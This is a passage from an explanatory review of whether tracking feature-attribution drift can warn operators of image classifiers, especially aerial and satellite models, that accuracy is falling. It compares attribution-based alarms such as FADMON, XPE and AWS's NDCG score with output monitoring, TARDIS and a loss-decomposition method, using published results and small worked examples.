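| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |

Suppose the new data contain only the first two combinations, in equal numbers. Each input is still 1 half the time, so testing each input separately shows no change. But the Shapley values, still measured against the training data, are always 0.5. In a similar simulation, Mougan and colleagues raised the correlation between two inputs from 0 to 0.2. Tests on the separate inputs gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while tests on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

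In the field example, though, the output also changed, from a mixture of 1 and −1 to always 1, so an operator watching only the outputs would have noticed. Monitoring outputs also worked almost as well as monitoring attributions in another of their simulations, where the correlation between inputs gradually increased. The attribution detector's AUC had a correlation of 0.99 with this increase, compared with 0.97 for a simple distance between the old and new outputs. The figure was only 0.18 for a detector trained on the raw inputs, probably because it was a logistic regression, which can't recognise a change in correlation when each input keeps its own distribution.

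An alarm doesn't always mean that accuracy has fallen. Mougan and colleagues describe a model that correctly adds two inputs, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. If the inputs swap ranges, the attributions change but the model is still correct. Accuracy can also fall without an alarm. If farmers replace one crop with another that looks the same from above, the images, attributions and outputs stay the same, but the outputs are now wrong.

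Mougan and colleagues experimented only on tabular data, mostly from the US census. For example, they trained a model on Californians' incomes in 2014 and applied it to other places in 2018. The attributions changed most for Puerto Rico, mainly because of place of birth. They say that the method can't predict a loss of accuracy and that its usefulness for images is an open question.

Cloud companies already sell a simpler version. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* describes an alarm that compares how features rank by attribution in the training data and the live data. If a(f) is a feature's attribution in the training data, the score is:

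NDCG = Σᵢ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ÷ Σᵢ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

where fᵢ is the feature ranked i-th in the training data and f′ᵢ the one ranked i-th in the live data. The score is 1 if the order is unchanged, and the software raises an alert below 0.90. In a made-up college admissions example, the training attributions are 0.70 for test score, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. If the order reverses, the score is 0.69. But if every attribution halves and the order stays the same, the score is still 1. AWS closed the monitoring service to new customers on 30 July 2026.

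### From tables to images

Comparing attributions pixel by pixel would detect differences that don't matter. Unlike a column in a table, which always means the same thing, a pixel in the corner of an image may show a roof in one crop and a tree in the next.

Graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges, present a similar problem. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) showed that merely renumbering the points shifted a simple attribution measure by 0.69 on artificial graphs and 0.83 on real ones. Grouping edges by their role in the graph eliminated the shift. For overhead images, an operator could group attributions by spectral band, wavelet scale or named parts such as roofs and roads.

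Iriarte, Azoubel and colleagues (2026), in *Drift detection on feature attributions for monitoring visual reinforcement learning models*, tried the cruder solution of discarding the positions. They studied a model that steers surveillance vessels around a port. Unlike a photograph classifier, it learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and its inputs are simulated diagrams in which coloured pixels represent vessels, obstacles and targets. Iriarte and colleagues knew of no earlier use of attribution drift detection on image-based models.

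Their program, FADMON, computes approximate Shapley values for every pixel, keeps the highest and lowest 2.5%, and sorts them by size. It then uses a statistical test to compare the sorted values with those from the training images. The researchers applied the same test to the images themselves, after compressing them, and to the model's output probabilities. They created six altered scenarios, three with extra obstacles and three with obstacles around a vessel, plus an unaltered one:

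| Values tested | Mean p-value, unaltered scenario | Altered scenarios with a mean p-value below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.757 | 2 of 6 |
| Output probabilities | 0.650 | 6 of 6 |
| Attributions | 0.553 | 6 of 6 |

The test on output probabilities detected every change that the test on attributions did, with less computation. Iriarte and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that attributions are still worthwhile because a person can look at the attribution maps after an alarm. But an operator could monitor the outputs and compute the maps only when an alarm goes off.

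The results may also be too optimistic. For each detector, the researchers chose the test setting that best separated the altered scenarios from the unaltered one, which an operator can't do before a failure. They repeated each experiment 30 times but used only one unaltered dataset, so the false alarm rate on ordinary new images is unknown. They also didn't report how much worse the model steered in the altered scenarios.

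*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) measured how much certain internal parts of CLIP contributed to its output for everyday photographs of cars from different years. These contributions correlated with the share of yellow cars (0.85) and the share of convertibles (0.71), which is some evidence that a model's internal signals can track what is in its images. Monitoring such signals could help an operator notice that the scenes have changed, but the study didn't test whether CLIP had become less accurate.

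### Does the alarm come before the failure?

An alarm is more useful if it comes before many predictions are wrong. Szandala and Raczkowski tested attributions as an early warning for graph classifiers that output a set of possible labels, designed to contain the right one 90% of the time. They gradually altered the graphs and recorded whether attributions changed before the sets stopped meeting this target.

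Their main measure tracked how much attribution disappeared from the edges the model originally relied on. In three of four gradual changes, it gave a warning a median of 8 to 13 time steps before the failure. In the fourth, the warning came 14 steps too late. A second measure, of how attribution was divided among the types of edge, gave an early warning in that case, but the researchers added it after seeing the first result.

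Szandala and Raczkowski explain the early warnings by redundant cues. If a model can use either of two cues and one fades, its attributions move to the other while its predictions stay correct. The aircraft classifier could behave this way as concrete gradually disappeared from its images. To test this explanation, they deleted the first cue before the drift began and measured each model's accuracy. Of 30 models, 18 passed their threshold of 96% accuracy. When the first cue later disappeared from the graphs, the alarm came a median of 29 steps before failure for these 18 models and typically 3.5 steps after failure for the other 12.

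The main measure also never triggered an alarm when the researchers added more background edges, even though the label sets failed in all 30 runs. Two simple measures of the graphs' structure detected this change in at least 97% of runs. The closest equivalent for an aerial classifier might be haze or noise that degrades the whole image without moving attribution away from the objects the classifier normally uses.

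### Attributing a loss of accuracy to shifted features

All these alarms detect change, but an operator wants to know which changes do harm. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, developed a method called XPE that estimates the loss of accuracy and divides it among the parts of the image:

1. Match the new images to labelled old ones by optimal transport, which finds the pairing with the smallest total difference.
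2. Assume that each new image has the same label as its match, and use that label to estimate the classifier's loss, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability of the right label falls.
3. Replace parts of the new image with the same parts of its match, and record how the loss changes.
4. Compute a Shapley value for each part from these changes.

Suppose the program matches a hazy photograph of a barn to a clear one and mixes their parts:

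| Roof | Surroundings | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 0.1 |
| Hazy | Clear | 0.5 |
| Clear | Hazy | 0.2 |
| Hazy | Hazy | 0.8 |

Haze on the roof adds 0.4 to the loss when the surroundings are clear and 0.6 when they are hazy, an average of 0.5. Haze on the surroundings adds 0.1 when the roof is clear and 0.3 when it is hazy, an average of 0.2. The two averages add up to the full 0.7 rise in loss. The roof's 0.5 is a Shapley value that measures how much the *change* in the roof contributed to the error, whereas an ordinary Shapley value would measure how much the roof contributed to the prediction.

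The estimate depends on the matching. Decker and colleagues prove that if the shift changes the probabilities of the labels by at most ε, and the loss can't exceed 1, the estimated average loss is within 2ε of the true one. But an operator without labels can't verify ε. If the program matches a flooded field to a dry one, it will assign the wrong label, count a correct prediction as an error, and attribute that error to the water.

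The researchers tested XPE on small images of handwritten digits, clothes, organs and chest X-rays, to which they had added simulated faults such as fog or scratches. Because they had the original images, they could shift groups of pixels back and measure how much the loss really fell. They then calculated the correlation between this fall and the importance that XPE had given to those pixels. For comparison, they also scored each pixel by how much its ordinary attribution differed between the new image and its match. Averaged over the four datasets, the correlations were:

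| Simulated fault | XPE | Difference in attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Dotted line | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Zigzag line | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Spatter | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| Fog | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Contrast | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Brightness | 0.44 | 0.00 |

Changes in attribution were therefore almost no help in identifying which pixels had caused the loss. Someone who monitors attributions and blames whatever changed most could misdiagnose the failure, though an attribution alarm might still detect that there is a fault.

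The comparison favours XPE because XPE calculates almost the same quantity as the test, using a matched image instead of the true original. XPE was also less accurate for fog, contrast and brightness, which resemble the changes between aerial surveys more than a scratch on the lens does.

As a possible remedy, Decker and colleagues removed the 5% of pixels that XPE ranked as contributing most to the loss caused by the faults, then retrained the model and measured how much of that loss remained. On clothing images 20% remained, but on chest X-rays 96% did, so removing the pixels hardly helped there.

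XPE was also tested on sound recordings and tables. As a model trained to recognise digits spoken by men was tested on groups with more and more women, XPE gave increasing importance to the frequencies that distinguish male and female voices. On four tables with missing values, its scores for the damaged column correlated only weakly with the true loss, at 0.12 or less in seven of eight cases.

Nobody appears to have tested XPE on overhead images, where matching would be harder. Digits are centred in the frame, but the closest match for a photograph of one farm may show a different farm with its barn in another corner. Swapping regions would then produce an image with parts of two barns or no barn at all. The paired solar-panel photographs would be a good test, because they come from a real change of provider and researchers could compare the program's matches with the true ones.

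### Two alternatives to attribution

Ekim and colleagues developed TARDIS, a detector of unfamiliar images that doesn't use attribution. It groups training images and new images by how similar the deployed model's internal activations are. If a group contains few training images, TARDIS provisionally labels the new images in that group as unfamiliar. It then trains a small classifier to recognise such images in future. The provisional labels were close to the best achievable in 13 of 17 tests on satellite images of land cover and disaster damage.

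TARDIS can show an operator which places on a map look unfamiliar to the model, so the operator knows where to send people to check. An attribution alarm for a whole batch of images doesn't show this, although the operator could also score each image separately. The model may still classify an unfamiliar image correctly, and TARDIS doesn't identify the feature that makes an image unfamiliar.

If the operator can label a sample of the new images, a method by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, splits the loss of accuracy into three parts. It uses a shared set of images, meaning those that could plausibly have come from either the old or the new data. The following error rates are invented:

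| Images | Relationship between image and label | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.10 |
| Shared | Old | 0.15 |
| Shared | New | 0.27 |
| New | New | 0.30 |

The first step, from 0.10 to 0.15, happens because difficult but familiar images have become more common. The second, from 0.15 to 0.27, happens because similar images now have different labels. The last, from 0.27 to 0.30, comes from images unlike those in the training data. Collecting more unfamiliar scenes would address only 0.03 of the 0.20 rise. The operator would do better to find out why the labels changed. For example, the two regions may define "cropland" differently.

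Cai and colleagues applied this method to satellite images of land use, where it helped explain why some domain adaptation methods fail to improve accuracy. Methods such as RevGrad, which match the network's internal representations of old and new images, can help with unfamiliar images. But they can't correct a change in the relationship between images and labels, and they may lower accuracy by making the representations of images with different labels more alike.

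The decomposition measures how much each kind of change contributes to the loss, which attribution maps can't do, but it doesn't show what has changed in the images. An operator might therefore use it first, and turn to attribution only if the problem seems to be how the images look.

### Use in Earth-observation services

There appears to be no documented case of an operational Earth-observation service monitoring attributions to detect failures. Operators may do it without publishing the results. The published evidence comes from tabular data, graph data, small images with simulated faults, and a simulated port.

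KAIST's *Development of Explainable AI-based Vessel Activity Monitoring*, part of a Korean coast guard project, describes a system that uses explainable AI to identify suspicious vessels from satellite images and ship-tracking signals. This is fairly close to tracking attributions after deployment, but explaining what a vessel is doing is a different task from checking whether the model's attributions have changed.

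Operators that publish how they monitor accuracy, such as those of the Internal Waves Service and the French solar-panel audit, rely on people to check detections. An operator could run attribution tracking alongside such checks for a year and count how often it flagged a problem before the experts noticed it. The operator could also count how often a simple test on the output probabilities would have given the same warning.
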